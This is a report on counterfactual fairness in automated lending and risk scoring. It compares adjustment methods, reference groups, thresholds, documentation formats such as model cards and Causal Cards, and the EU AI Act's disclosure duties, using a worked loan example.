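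The two methods also give different results for who has been most disadvantaged. Bothmann and colleagues tried both on 1,000 German credit records. With their own method, the four women who gained most were aged 20 to 22. All four had small savings, which the adjustment moved into the better category, and their predicted chance of being a good credit risk rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8. With fairadapt, the four who gained most were aged 24 to 37. In simulations where the true ranking was known, the rankings from Bothmann and colleagues' method were closer to it (an average correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for fairadapt). But they had given their method the same type of equations that generated the data, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

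Modellers must also decide whether to adjust the past outcomes that the model learns from. Suppose the lender raises women's incomes in the data but leaves their repayment records unchanged, and accepts occupation as a fair influence. Women will have repaid less often than their adjusted incomes suggest. The model may then use occupation as a stand-in for sex, even if occupation has no effect on repayment. Plečko and Meinshausen recommend adjusting the outcomes too.

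Adjusting the outcomes changes the meaning of accuracy, because the modeller then tests predictions against repayments that never happened. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* reports both methods' results on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin. The models' scores for ranking approved applicants above refused ones barely differed, at 0.716 on the original data, 0.712 with fairadapt and 0.713 with the other method (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance). The paper warns against comparing the last two scores directly with the first, because they measure success at predicting adjusted outcomes. A deployer that advertises fairness with no loss of accuracy should therefore say which outcomes it tested against.

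### Pretrained models that need no graph

*FairPFN* aims to spare users from drawing a causal graph. It generates about 1.5 million artificial causal models, produces outcomes from each with and without the influence of a protected attribute, and trains a neural network to use data containing that influence to predict the outcomes without it. A user supplies a dataset, says which column holds the protected attribute, and receives adjusted predictions without further training.

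On the law school data and the Adult census records, the average effect of the protected attribute on the predictions was below 0.01. For individuals, changing the attribute and its consequences altered the prediction by less than 0.05 on the law school data and less than 0.2 on the Adult data. These are good results, but the developers had to assume a causal graph for each dataset to calculate them. A deployer can use the tool without a graph but needs one to check whether it worked.

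The assumptions are now in the artificial training data, where users are less likely to notice them. Every artificial model has a single protected attribute, which has two values and no causes. When the developers tested FairPFN on data in which the attribute did have causes, it behaved like an ordinary classifier. A lender that used it to adjust for disability, which can have causes, might therefore get unadjusted predictions and believe they were fair. The tool also adjusts only for the attribute it is given. In the law school data, it removed the influence of race, but its predictions were more strongly correlated with sex than those of the unconstrained model. It is also trained to remove every effect of the attribute, so users can't exempt pathways they consider fair.

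### What a flip test leaves out

All these procedures take into account how the protected attribute has affected the rest of a person's record, whereas a flip test changes only the attribute, or a sign of it such as a name. Auditors of language models often run flip tests by submitting the same CV or loan application under different names and comparing the answers. The test is easy to run, needs no causal graph and can reveal a serious fault, but it measures only the direct effect. A flip test of the lender that gives men 3 extra points would detect those points but not the 10 that come through income.

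One of the methods that *FairPFN* uses for comparison adapts the flip test to adjust predictions. It makes one prediction with the recorded attribute and another with the attribute flipped, then averages the two. This was the best strategy in simulated data where the attribute affected the outcome only directly, but it can't remove the influence the attribute has already had on someone's income or grades.

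In the lending example, the flip test and counterfactual fairness give opposite verdicts on both versions of the lender's rule:

| Rule | Flip test: sex changes, income stays at 34 | Counterfactual fairness: income changes too |
|---|---|---|
| Approve at 40, with no adjustment | Refused either way: pass | Refused as a woman, approved as a man: fail |
| Add 10 to women's incomes, then approve at 40 | Approved as a woman, refused as a man: fail | Approved either way: pass |

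The second rule fails the flip test because a man on 34 isn't her counterpart. Both tests check what would happen if the applicant were a man, and people call both counterfactual. It is therefore nearly useless to report that a system "passed counterfactual testing" without stating what the tester held fixed.

### The reference group and the threshold

So far, the lender has adjusted women's incomes to the men's level. It could instead adjust men's incomes to the women's level, or move both groups to the midpoint. All three remove the difference between the groups. If the threshold stays at 40, they lead to different decisions about the applicant and her male counterpart, who earns 44:

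| Reference level | Her adjusted income | His adjusted income | Decision for both at 40 | Threshold that would restore the original decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 44 | 44 | Approved | 40 |
| Midpoint | 39 | 39 | Refused | 35 |
| Women | 34 | 34 | Refused | 30 |

With women as the reference group, the rule is counterfactually fair even though the woman gains nothing and the man loses a loan that he would have received before the lender tried to be fair.

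The last column shows that shifting the reference level has the same effect as moving the threshold. Write *r* for the reference group's average income and *t* for the threshold. Everyone's adjusted income is *r* + U, so the lender approves an applicant when

$$r + U \ge t, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad U \ge t-r$$

The decisions depend only on the difference between *t* and *r*. A lender that announces "we raised women to the men's level" and quietly moves the threshold to 50 makes the same decisions as one that lowers men to the women's level and keeps the threshold at 40. A reader needs both *t* and *r* to know who gets a loan.

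The original adjustment can be accurately described as raising women's incomes to the men's level or as approving men at 40 and women at 30. Supporters may prefer the first description and critics the second. Silva discusses accepting disadvantaged applicants who fall just short of the usual threshold, and calls the allowance a "fudge-factor" whose size would be contentious. A causal model at least provides a reason for the size. The lender can defend an allowance of 10 with evidence about pay and hours, and a critic can argue that the evidence supports 7.

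Bothmann and colleagues regard men, women or something in between as "equally valid" reference groups from a fairness perspective. When they reversed the direction of adjustment in a simulation, people's order stayed almost the same (an average correlation of 0.96), but the general level of the predictions shifted. That shift hardly matters to a college that fills 100 places from the top of a list, but it changes how many people get loans from a lender with a fixed threshold. Bothmann and colleagues recommend adjusting the smaller group to the larger one because the estimates are then more reliable. This is sensible statistical advice, but such a lender's choice of reference group also affects how generously it lends, so it shouldn't base that choice on group size alone.

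### Three normative questions

Bothmann and colleagues ask three normative questions about the protected attributes, the measure of merit (which they call "worthiness") and how treatment should depend on merit. A threshold answers the third question. They write such an answer as a treatment function, *t* = *s*(*w*), where *w* is a person's merit and *t* is now the treatment they receive. They require that more merit never leads to worse treatment. Proportional treatment, where *s*(*w*) = *kw*, meets this condition, as do giving everyone the same treatment and a tax rate that rises in steps with income.

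The lender can choose among many rules that satisfy the condition, including thresholds of 30, 40 and 50 and a sliding scale that offers smaller loans to people with lower adjusted incomes. A threshold of 40 treats adjusted incomes of 41 and 90 alike but treats 39 and 41 differently. Anyone who believes that unequal people should always be treated unequally would reject such a threshold, and Bothmann and colleagues note that this view requires a stricter condition. With a sliding scale, the choice of reference group would affect the size of the applicant's loan rather than whether she gets one.

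The reference group determines the lender's scale for measuring merit, so whoever sets the threshold needs to know which group was used. In many banks, data scientists might choose the reference group while a credit committee sets the threshold. If the scientists change the reference to the midpoint and the committee keeps the threshold at 40, the applicant loses her loan even though nobody decided to refuse people like her.

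### Who gains and who loses

An adjustment that helps a group on average can hurt many of its members. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann and colleagues tested their approach on the COMPAS records, with white defendants as the reference group. They adjusted non-white defendants' prior convictions, the severity of the charge and the record of whether they reoffended. They trained one model on the original data and another on the adjusted data, and compared their predictions for people outside the training data.

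| Change in predicted chance of reoffending | Non-white defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −9.2 percentage points | −0.5 percentage points |
| Share with a lower prediction | 76% | 41% |
| Share with a higher prediction | 24% | 59% |

The new model gave nearly a quarter of the non-white defendants a higher predicted chance of reoffending. This seems to be mainly because it gives less weight to prior convictions. Each extra conviction raised the predicted odds of reoffending by about 16% in the original model and by about 5% in the new one. The change lowers predictions for people with long records and raises them for people with none. For a 63-year-old non-white man with 23 convictions, which the adjustment reduced to 15, the predicted chance fell from 83% to 30%. For a 54-year-old non-white man with no convictions to adjust, it rose from 15% to 22%. The method did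 not adjust white defendants' records, yet the prediction for a 50-year-old white woman with 30 convictions fell from 94% to 53%.

Bothmann and colleagues interpret a higher prediction in the adjusted world as a sign that the person had benefited from discrimination in the real one. That interpretation is hard to accept in the case of the man with no convictions, whose record didn't change. A simpler explanation is that the new model relies less on convictions for everyone. The experiment was meant as an illustration and used a deliberately simple causal graph, so its percentages are weak evidence of how a court's system would behave. But it shows that a deployer can truthfully report a 9-point improvement for a group while about one in four of its members get a worse score.

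Whether a worse score matters depends on the threshold. If a court treats anyone above 50% as high risk, the man with 23 convictions is no longer in that category, while the man with none is still well below 50%. The white woman's prediction falls by 41 points, but the court still treats her as high risk. A disclosure should therefore count both the predictions and the decisions that change.

People can also lose out when members of their own group overtake them. The order of non-white defendants changed between the two COMPAS models. Rosenblatt and Witter propose that a fair method should preserve the original order within each group, which they think makes it easier to trust. Their simple method does this by mapping each person's rank within their group to the same rank in the whole population. Silva questions why a fair prediction should follow the order of an unfair one. If discrimination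 harmed some women more than others, a good correction should change their order. On either view, changes in order should be disclosed, because someone who has dropped below a colleague with a similar record will want a reason.

### Whether counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter also argue that counterfactual fairness is "basically" demographic parity. If they are right, deployers could skip the causal model and equalise the rates of favourable decisions across groups.

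The argument that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent has two parts. First, if a predictor uses only unmeasured factors, and these have the same distribution in every group, then its predictions will too. In the lending example, half of the men and half of the women have a U of at least zero, so the adjusted rule approves half of each. Second, any predictor that already satisfies demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair if its output is declared to be the unmeasured factor, because it then depends only on something unrelated to sex.

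Silva accepts the first argument only in a special case and rejects the second. The lending example contains a counterexample to each. Under the advertising explanation, sex accounts for only 5 of the income gap of 10, so a counterfactually fair lender adds 5 to women's incomes. Women's adjusted incomes then average 35, compared with 40 for men, and the lender approves a smaller share of women. Approval rates also differ when the modeller exempts a pathway as fair.

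The second argument uses the rival model in which women earn 30 − U. If the lender adds 10 to women's incomes, it approves half of each group, so the rule satisfies demographic parity. But the woman who earns 34 would have earned 36 as a man, and the lender would have refused her. The rule is therefore not counterfactually fair to her.

Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem lets the modeller choose the causal model after seeing the predictor, so they could correctly reply that they never claimed otherwise. But that freedom makes the theorem much less useful to a lender. Silva objects that calling something an unmeasured cause doesn't make it one. Nobody should accept a causal model whose only merit is that it makes the existing system look fair.

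Other group measures can also correspond to counterfactual fairness, depending on how the data arose. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out three cases:

| How the bias arose | Example | Equivalent group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the recorded outcome | Race affects whether the police record a crime, but not whether someone commits it | Demographic parity |
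| Selection by outcome | Sick people and richer people are more likely to have the laboratory tests that put them in the data | Equalised odds |
| Selection by predictors | People choose a bank partly because of their finances and their group | Calibration |

These equivalences hold only if the protected attribute has no effect on the true outcome and no causes in the model, and if no effects cancel out. Our lender doesn't meet the first condition, because sex affects income and income affects repayment. So no single group measure can replace the causal analysis, and a deployer that relies on one should say which of the three cases it thinks applies.

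Deployers should nevertheless publish group outcomes, because outsiders can check them without trusting anyone's causal model. Suppose a lender says it has removed every effect of sex and that its male and female applicants don't otherwise differ. Approval rates should then be about equal, and a large gap would show that something in the claim is wrong. Equal rates wouldn't prove the claim, as the rival model shows. In the Wisconsin mortgage data, *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* reports that the gap in predicted approval between Black and white applicants shrank from about 19 percentage points to about 1 under both methods. This is good evidence that the adjustment equalised the groups, but it can't show that any particular Black applicant got the prediction they would have had if they were white.

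### Items for the disclosure record

1. Procedure: the method and software version, the variables and past outcomes that it adjusts, and any random draws. If the deployer ran a flip test, the record should say so and state what the tester held fixed.
2. Rank assumption: what the method assumes would stay the same about a person, such as their rank among people of their own sex, and whether the deployer offers this as a fact or as a rule of fairness. For a pretrained model, the record should describe the assumptions in its training data.
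3. Reference group: whose level serves as the standard, who chose it, and why.
4. Threshold or other treatment function: the rule that turns an adjusted prediction into a decision, stated together with the reference group and in unadjusted terms. The lender might write: "We adjust women's incomes to the men's level and approve at 40. This has the same effect as approving men at 40 and women at 30."
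5. Use of the attribute at decision time: whether the system needs each applicant's sex or race to reach a decision, and what happens to people who don't state it.
6. Gains and losses: how many people in each group get a better or worse prediction, how many get a different decision, and what those who lose have in common.
7. Group outcomes: approval and error rates for each group before and after the adjustment. The record should say whether the deployer measured errors against real outcomes or adjusted ones.

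## What should a complete disclosure contain, and which existing formats come close?

So far, 28 items have been listed for attributes, causal graph, unfair influences and adjustment. A lender could complete all of them without explaining to an applicant why she got her loan, because the decision depends on how the choices combine. A complete disclosure therefore has to connect the choices. For each one, it should state what the deployer chose, whether the choice rests on evidence or values, who made it, and how decisions would change under the main alternative.

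Researchers, lawyers and a standards body have designed formats for documenting datasets, models and fairness tests. One way to judge these formats is to imagine the lender filling in each one.

### What the existing formats ask about value judgements

Two older formats, datasheets and model cards, inspired most of the later ones. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), datasheets describe how a dataset was created, what it contains and what it is for. Model cards do something similar for trained models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed them as one- or two-page documents to accompany each released model.

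In a model card, developers explain why they report results for some groups and not others, and why they chose their performance measures and decision thresholds. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that those who run a surveillance system may want it to miss few of the people it should detect, while those under surveillance may want few false alarms. Developers should list both error rates and explain which one they prioritised. On a model card, the lender would give its error rates for women and men and justify its threshold of 40. It could mention its adjustment in the technical details, under "fairness constraints", but the card has no prompt for explaining why the lender counts shorter hours as an unfair influence.

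BiMi Sheets document the methods that developers use to reduce bias. Their designers first checked the online documentation of 20 such methods in five software toolkits. For 13, they could not find a clear statement of which combinations of protected attributes the method could handle. A BiMi Sheet supplies that information, along with the method's definition of fairness and any guarantee it offers. But the sheet is the same for everyone who uses the method, so two lenders could run the same software and cite the same sheet even if they disagreed about whether to count shorter hours as unfair.

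The Causal Card, proposed in *Causal Humility*, is the only one of these forms with a dedicated place for the causal graph. It has six parts:

1. The decision, the people it concerns and the exact fairness claim.
2. The causal graph or graphs, and whether experts or an algorithm produced them.
3. The assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion, including judgements about which pathways are permissible.
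4. Whether the finding survives plausible alternatives, and which choices cause disagreement.
5. The status of the claim: stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved.
6. What the institution did in response, such as ordering a further review, restricting the system's use or declining to call it fair.

The status applies to a single claim, so one graph can support a stable claim and an unresolved one. The lender might have solid evidence that employers pay women less for the same work but hardly any about who saw its advertisements. Its claim that our applicant would have earned at least 40 as a man is assumption-sensitive, because it fails if less than 6 of the gap of 10 is an effect of sex. The three grades have no numerical cut-offs, so two analysts could grade the same evidence differently. The card also lacks fields for the reference group and the threshold. *Causal Humility* calls for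 the institution's final decision to remain separate from the technical analysis, but the card has no field for the names of the people who made that decision.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, designed Fairness Cards for generative models, which produce text, images or sound. Their experiment shows why a disclosure needs to document the test used. They had one language model write 3,200 short texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, and searched the texts for stereotyped words such as "submissive" and "fanatical". Their rule flagged the model if more than 5% of the texts about any group contained such a word. The worst rate for any group was 23% when the model continued a story and 4% when it wrote a hiring memo. An audit that used only stories would therefore have flagged the model, while one that used only memos would have passed it.

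A Fairness Card has eight mandatory fields. In two of them, the developer must justify the thresholds for passing a fairness test and state whose perspective defines harm. Those two questions would be useful to a lender too. But Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that the cards do not directly solve fairness problems in decisions about jobs, credit or services, so a lender would do better to use the two questions than the whole form.

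Yap and Lim (2022), in *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting*, propose something closer to a company's annual sustainability report. Companies would disclose their uses of machine learning, their fairness measures, their methods for reducing bias, and their datasets. Under a "comply or explain" rule, a company could leave something out if it explained why. The report would also explain why the company rejected other fairness measures and how it handled conflicts between them. Yap and Lim want the bias-reduction method reported next to the fairness measure because a method can improve a score without removing the bias. They cite techniques for removing gender associations from the numerical representations of words that language software uses. The techniques scored well on the chosen measure, but most of the associations could still be recovered from the data.

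The engineering association IEEE (2025) publishes the only formal standard in this group, IEEE 7003-2024. Its summary lists criteria for choosing validation data, guidelines for communicating the limits within which developers have validated an algorithm, and ways to keep users from misreading the algorithm's output. According to IEEE's working group, the standard centres on a "bias profile" and is meant to make the best use of "productive bias" while reducing "harmful bias". Deciding whether a bias is productive or harmful is a value judgement, and neither the summary nor the working group's description explains how an organisation should make it.

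In the table, "yes" means that a format directly calls for the information, and "partly" means that it covers only some of the information. Model cards, for example, list the organisation that developed the model but not the people who made each choice. The IEEE column is based on the two public descriptions of the standard, which are much shorter than the standard itself. The table omits datasheets because they document data rather than decisions.

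| Information | Model cards | BiMi Sheets | Causal Cards | Fairness Cards | Yap and Lim | IEEE 7003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected attributes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not mentioned |
| Causal graph | No | No | Yes | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Unfair pathways | No | No | Yes | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Adjustment method | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
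| Decision rule | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Not mentioned |
| Uncertainty | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Who decided | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Not mentioned |
| User test reported with the proposal | No | No | No | No | No | Not mentioned |

None of the five research proposals reports a test with the people who would fill in the form or read it. *Causal Humility* acknowledges this. Mitchell and colleagues left the question of how readers interpret model cards to future work. The BiMi Sheets paper draws on earlier studies of what practitioners need but reports no trial of the sheets. Vladimirova and colleagues filled in two cards, one of them for an invented chatbot, and Yap and Lim applied their framework to two past controversies. Some of the formats are nevertheless in use. The model-sharing site Hugging Face has built model cards into its service, and the BiMi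 website opened with 24 sheets. That is evidence that developers can fill in such forms, but not that an applicant or a regulator would understand them.

A Causal Card comes closest to a complete disclosure for a counterfactually fair system, especially if it adds the model card's questions about thresholds. Even the combined form would not prompt the lender to name its reference group, or to record who made each value judgement and when.

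### A filled record for the lending example

The record below fills those gaps for the invented lender. It combines the items listed so far, and no standards body has adopted it.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply. Yearly incomes, in thousands, are spread evenly between 20 and 40 for the women and between 30 and 50 for the men. The lender adds 10 to each woman's income and approves anyone whose adjusted income is at least 40. It therefore approves 500 women and 500 men, including our applicant, whose income rises from 34 to 44. The last two columns show what would happen to her, and how many women would get loans, if the lender changed only that entry.

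| Field | Lender's entry | Type | Main alternative | Her result | Women approved (now 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | Sex | Normative | None | 34: refused | 0 |
| Attributes left out | Ethnicity and disability, because we hold no data | Normative | Protect them too | Unknown | Unknown |
| Source of sex | Applicants' own statements, which we assume are accurate | Empirical | Software that guesses from names, right for 90% of each sex | 42: approved, if labelled a woman | 360 |
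| Effect of sex on income | The whole gap of 10 (4 from pay, 6 from hours) | Empirical | 5, if our advertising explains the rest | 39: refused | 250 |
| Her male counterpart | Whatever raises a woman's income would also raise a man's | Empirical, but untestable | It would lower a man's | 36: refused | 500, but the other half |
| Unfair pathways | Pay and hours | Normative | Pay only | 38: refused | 200 |
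| Reference group | Men | Normative | Midpoint, with the threshold still at 40 | 39: refused | 250 |
| Threshold | 40 | Normative | 45 | 44: refused | 250 |
| Risk to the borrower | No minimum actual income; lower payments for borrowers in difficulty | Normative | Minimum actual income of 35 | 34: refused | 250 |
| Response to uncertainty | Adjust by our best estimate and review it every year | Normative | No adjustment until the evidence is settled | 34: refused | 0 |
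| Who decided | Analysts settled the empirical entries and the credit committee the normative ones, on 2 March 2026 | Normative | A panel that includes applicants | Unknown | Unknown |

The applicant would lose her loan under eight of the alternatives, six of which are normative. Better data could therefore settle at most two of the choices her loan depends on, and one of those two rests on an assumption that nobody can test. A woman who earns 37 would lose the loan under only three alternatives: protecting no attribute, postponing the adjustment, and adopting the rival assumption about male counterparts.

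The last two columns are both necessary. Under the rival assumption, the lender would still approve 500 women, but they would be the women who now earn the least. A reader who saw only the total would think nothing had changed.

The table changes one entry at a time, which can mislead when two entries interact. The reference group and the threshold do interact, so the lender should present them together, as it does here.

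A lender could make its choice of threshold look unimportant by listing a weak option in the "main alternative" column. Had it compared its threshold of 40 with 41 instead of 45, our applicant would have kept her loan under the alternative, and the number of women approved would have fallen only to 450. People outside the team should suggest at least some of the alternatives, and the lender should explain why it considers each listed alternative the strongest.

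A real record would be longer and less exact, because the lender would have dozens of variables, its estimates would have margins of error, and the effect of sex would differ from person to person. The lender could report ranges for results such as the share of borderline applicants who would lose their loans under each alternative.

### Who needs which part

Mitchell and colleagues list seven audiences for a model card, including software developers, policymakers and "impacted individuals" who might use it to seek a remedy. A one- or two-page document is unlikely to work for all of them, because it has too little detail for an auditor and too much technical language for most applicants. Keeping one full record and drawing shorter documents from it would work better.

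The affected person needs to know what the lender assumed about her, how this changed the result, and how to correct or challenge it. Our applicant's letter might read: "We treated your income as 44,000 because we estimate that you would earn 10,000 more if you were a man. You will repay the loan from your actual income of 34,000. If we had treated shorter hours as a fair reason for lower income, we would have refused the loan." The letter should also state which sex the lender has on file, because a clerical error there would lower her adjusted income by 10,000.

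Men need the explanation too. The lender refuses a man who earns 39 and approves a woman who earns 30. The man may well think this unfair, and he is entitled to an honest account of the policy. If the lender explains its adjustment only to the people who gain from it, the policy will be harder to defend once the others hear of it.

The public needs to know what choices were made, the reasons for them, which bodies were responsible and what the results were for each group. Yap and Lim describe what can happen without this information. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, gave him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not explain the difference. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no breach of fair lending law. Spouses could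 get different results because, for example, only one was named on the mortgage, or one held several credit cards and the other held one.

Yap and Lim argue that a full list of the characteristics used in the scoring would have reduced the misunderstanding. It plausibly would have, but it would not have settled whether using them was fair. If sex influences whose name goes on a mortgage, then counting the mortgage lets sex influence the credit limit. Goldman Sachs would also have had to disclose whether it considered that pathway fair, and why.

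Auditors need enough material to reproduce the results: the data or supervised access to it, the code, the rival graphs and the versions the lender discarded. Yap and Lim also suggest that companies let the public try their systems through a limited interface. To test counterfactual fairness, that interface would have to recalculate an applicant's income when a visitor changed the applicant's sex, and show that it had done so. If it kept the income at 34, it would only run a flip test, which the lender's rule fails.

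A regulator needs everything an auditor sees, plus committee minutes, complaints and staff objections. It may also want to compare lenders, which requires them all to use the same fields and units and to state thresholds relative to the same reference group.

### Reasons to withhold, and what they justify

Companies often cite trade secrecy as a reason not to disclose. Yap and Lim reply that a company can describe its methods for reducing bias while revealing little or nothing about the model, so secrecy doesn't justify hiding those methods. They would also let companies choose how precisely to describe a model, from its general class to its exact type. Our lender's rule uses a single variable, so disclosing the adjustment and the threshold reveals the whole rule. A lender with 50 variables could disclose that it raises women's incomes by 10,000 without revealing how much weight income carries.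 If it had good commercial reasons to keep its exact threshold from competitors, it could publish the results for a few typical applicants and show the threshold to its auditor.

Gaming is a more serious worry for this kind of adjustment than for most. Once men know that the lender adds 10,000 to women's incomes, a man who earns 34,000 could get the loan by declaring himself a woman. The lender could check identity documents, but this would intrude on applicants' privacy and might wrongly exclude some transgender applicants. Keeping the adjustment secret would offer little protection, because a few applicants could work it out by comparing their letters. The lender would have to estimate how common such false declarations are and weigh that against every honest applicant's interest in an explanation.

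Deployers can also game disclosures, as the comparison between thresholds of 40 and 41 shows, and this is a reason to disclose more. Vladimirova and colleagues concede that developers could choose flattering prompts for a Fairness Card. They recommend keeping the same prompts across versions and publishing the result for the worst-off group with a margin of error.

Privacy justifies withholding some data. If only one woman from a small minority applied in a given month, a public table of results by sex and ethnicity would reveal whether she got her loan. Vladimirova and colleagues would allow developers to omit very small groups from the results or combine them with others, provided they state how this limits the conclusions. Yap and Lim would let a company keep its dataset private if an independent auditor examined it and published a report. They warn that removing personal details before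 releasing data is less reliable, because the altered data may look more or less fair than the original. Companies should therefore describe any alterations.

The best argument for shorter documents is that few applicants would read 28 items, and one who tried might miss the two that mattered. But each summary could lose a qualification, as *Causal Humility* warns. The deployer can guard against this by putting any assumption that could reverse a decision into every version, including the letter to the applicant. Each version should also give the full record's date, version number and location.

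These objections mostly concern data, code and exact formulas. They seldom apply to an entry such as "we count shorter hours as an unfair influence", which contains no personal data and reveals little about the model. The comply-or-explain approach suits the empirical entries, where "we have no evidence on this" can be an honest explanation for leaving one blank. Deployers should have to complete the normative entries, because an organisation that has made a choice can always state it.

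### Who writes, signs and revises the record

Developers and deployers know different things. Yap and Lim discuss Robert Julian-Borchak Williams, a Black man whom police in Michigan wrongfully arrested for shoplifting after face-recognition software falsely matched him. Dataworks Plus sold the software, and two other companies had built components of it. The software gave investigators a row of possible matches with confidence scores, and they decided what to do next. Dataworks Plus's general manager said the company had not formally measured accuracy or bias. Yap and Lim argue that the company should have reported error rates for each demographic group and explained to users how to interpret them.

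A similar division suits counterfactual fairness. The developer of an adjustment tool should document how it works, what it assumes and where it has failed in tests. The lender should document the attributes, pathways, reference group and threshold it chooses, because these depend on what the loans are for and who applies. But if a tool uses the larger group as the reference by default, a lender may adopt that value judgement without noticing. The developer should therefore list all such defaults, and the lender should record whether it accepted or changed each one.

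Within the lender, the people who analyse the evidence should not also make the value judgements by default. *Causal Humility* draws the same line: analysts document assumptions and limits, while decisions about permissible pathways and acceptable uncertainty may need lawyers, outside experts and affected people. One possible division for the lender is:

| Part | Writes | Signs | Revise when |
|---|---|---|---|
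| Protected attributes | Legal and policy staff | Board | The law, the product or the mix of applicants changes |
| Causal graph and size of effects | Analysts and subject experts | Head of analytics | New evidence appears, or the lender changes how it recruits applicants |
| Unfair pathways | Policy staff, after consulting applicants | Board | The facts behind a reason change, or a complaint succeeds |
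| Adjustment method | Developer, with checks by the lender's analysts | Both organisations | Either one changes the software or its settings |
| Reference group, threshold and risk to borrowers | Credit staff | Credit committee | Any of the three changes |
| Results for each group | Analysts | Independent auditor | At least once a year |

For a public agency, an elected body could take the board's place. The head of analytics vouches for the evidence by signing the estimate of 10, while the credit committee signs the threshold and so accepts responsibility for a policy that could not have been chosen on evidence alone. Neither signature guarantees honesty. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommend outside audits as well. Yap and Lim suggest rewards for whistleblowers and penalties for companies that deliberately omit things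 without explanation.

Staff should write and date each entry when they make the choice. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, many interviewees reported that their organisations kept no formal record of fairness requirements and relied on internal meetings. If the lender worked that way, it could not show a year later whether it had classified shorter hours as unfair before our applicant applied or only after someone complained.

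Some revisions, such as a lower estimate of the effect of sex, will change who gets a loan. The lender should announce in advance whether these revisions apply only to new applications, so that borrowers know whether their existing loans could be affected.

The lender also needs to keep its old records. Mitchell and colleagues describe two versions of a program that scores online comments for "toxicity". The first performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. A card that described only the fifth version would not help someone whose comment the first had misjudged. Similarly, a woman whom the lender refused in March needs the record in force then, and the lender should keep it available for at least as long as she can challenge the decision.

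## What do current laws require to be disclosed?

Most of the lender's record would be voluntary. Laws in the EU, the US and the UK require organisations to disclose facts such as which data a system uses, how accurate it is, how often it selects people from each group, or why it refused someone. None of the laws discussed here mentions a causal graph, an unfair pathway or a reference group. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of the value judgements. From December 2027, developers will have to record their assumptions and the rationale for their design, but these records will be for regulators. In the US, a lender that described its adjustment candidly would probably be describing an unlawful practice.

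### What the EU AI Act requires

Most duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, filter job applications or decide who gets public benefits. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices (amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

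Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender that introduces its adjustment in 2026 could therefore avoid the duties for years. It is unclear whether moving the reference group from men to the midpoint would count as a significant change, even though our applicant would lose her loan as a result.

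The most relevant provision is Annex IV, which lists what a developer must put in its technical documentation. (The Act calls developers "providers", and a bank that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.) The developer must describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", including those about the groups of people on whom deployers will use the system. It must also explain what the system optimises for and any trade-offs the developer made to comply with the Act. It must report its tests for potentially discriminatory impacts, and the people responsible must date and sign the test reports. Article 10 also requires the developer to formulate assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

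A conscientious developer could fit most of a disclosure record under these headings. For example, counting shorter hours as an unfair influence is a design choice, and the reason for it is a rationale. But a developer who wrote only that it "removed gender bias with a standard pre-processing method in order to meet Article 10" would also have described a design choice and given a rationale. Annex IV doesn't require the developer to separate evidence from value judgements, name the person who made each judgement, or show how decisions would change under a different one. The threshold may be missing if the bank sets it after buying the system.

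The public will not see this documentation. Developers write it for the national authorities that supervise the market and for the bodies that certify some systems. Article 77 also gives access to public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law, if they need the documents for their work. Since the Omnibus, they request the documents through the market authority. They can also ask that authority to organise a test of the system if the documents don't show whether someone has broken the law. An equality body is probably the reader best placed to question a developer's rationale.

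Deployers receive less information. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. Where applicable, they must also include the information a deployer needs to interpret the output. This arguably covers the reference group, which a bank needs to know before it sets a threshold. The Act doesn't explicitly require this, so a bank that buys a system should require the information in its contract.

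Lenders must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The same duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and life and health insurers, but not to an ordinary private employer. The assessment covers:

1. how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system
2. which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific harm they risk
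3. how people will oversee it
4. what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

Our lender would have to consider women who borrow on an adjusted income and can't repay, and perhaps men it refuses at 39. It wouldn't have to explain why it finds those risks acceptable. It would have to send the results to the market authority, using a template that the EU's AI Office must develop. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database.

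The Act gives individuals two rights. Deployers must tell them that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case. Under Article 86, someone who considers that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can also demand an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the exemption for systems already in use seems to leave almost nothing for it to cover before December 2027. It also doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right, as data protection law often does.

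### The right to an explanation in data protection law

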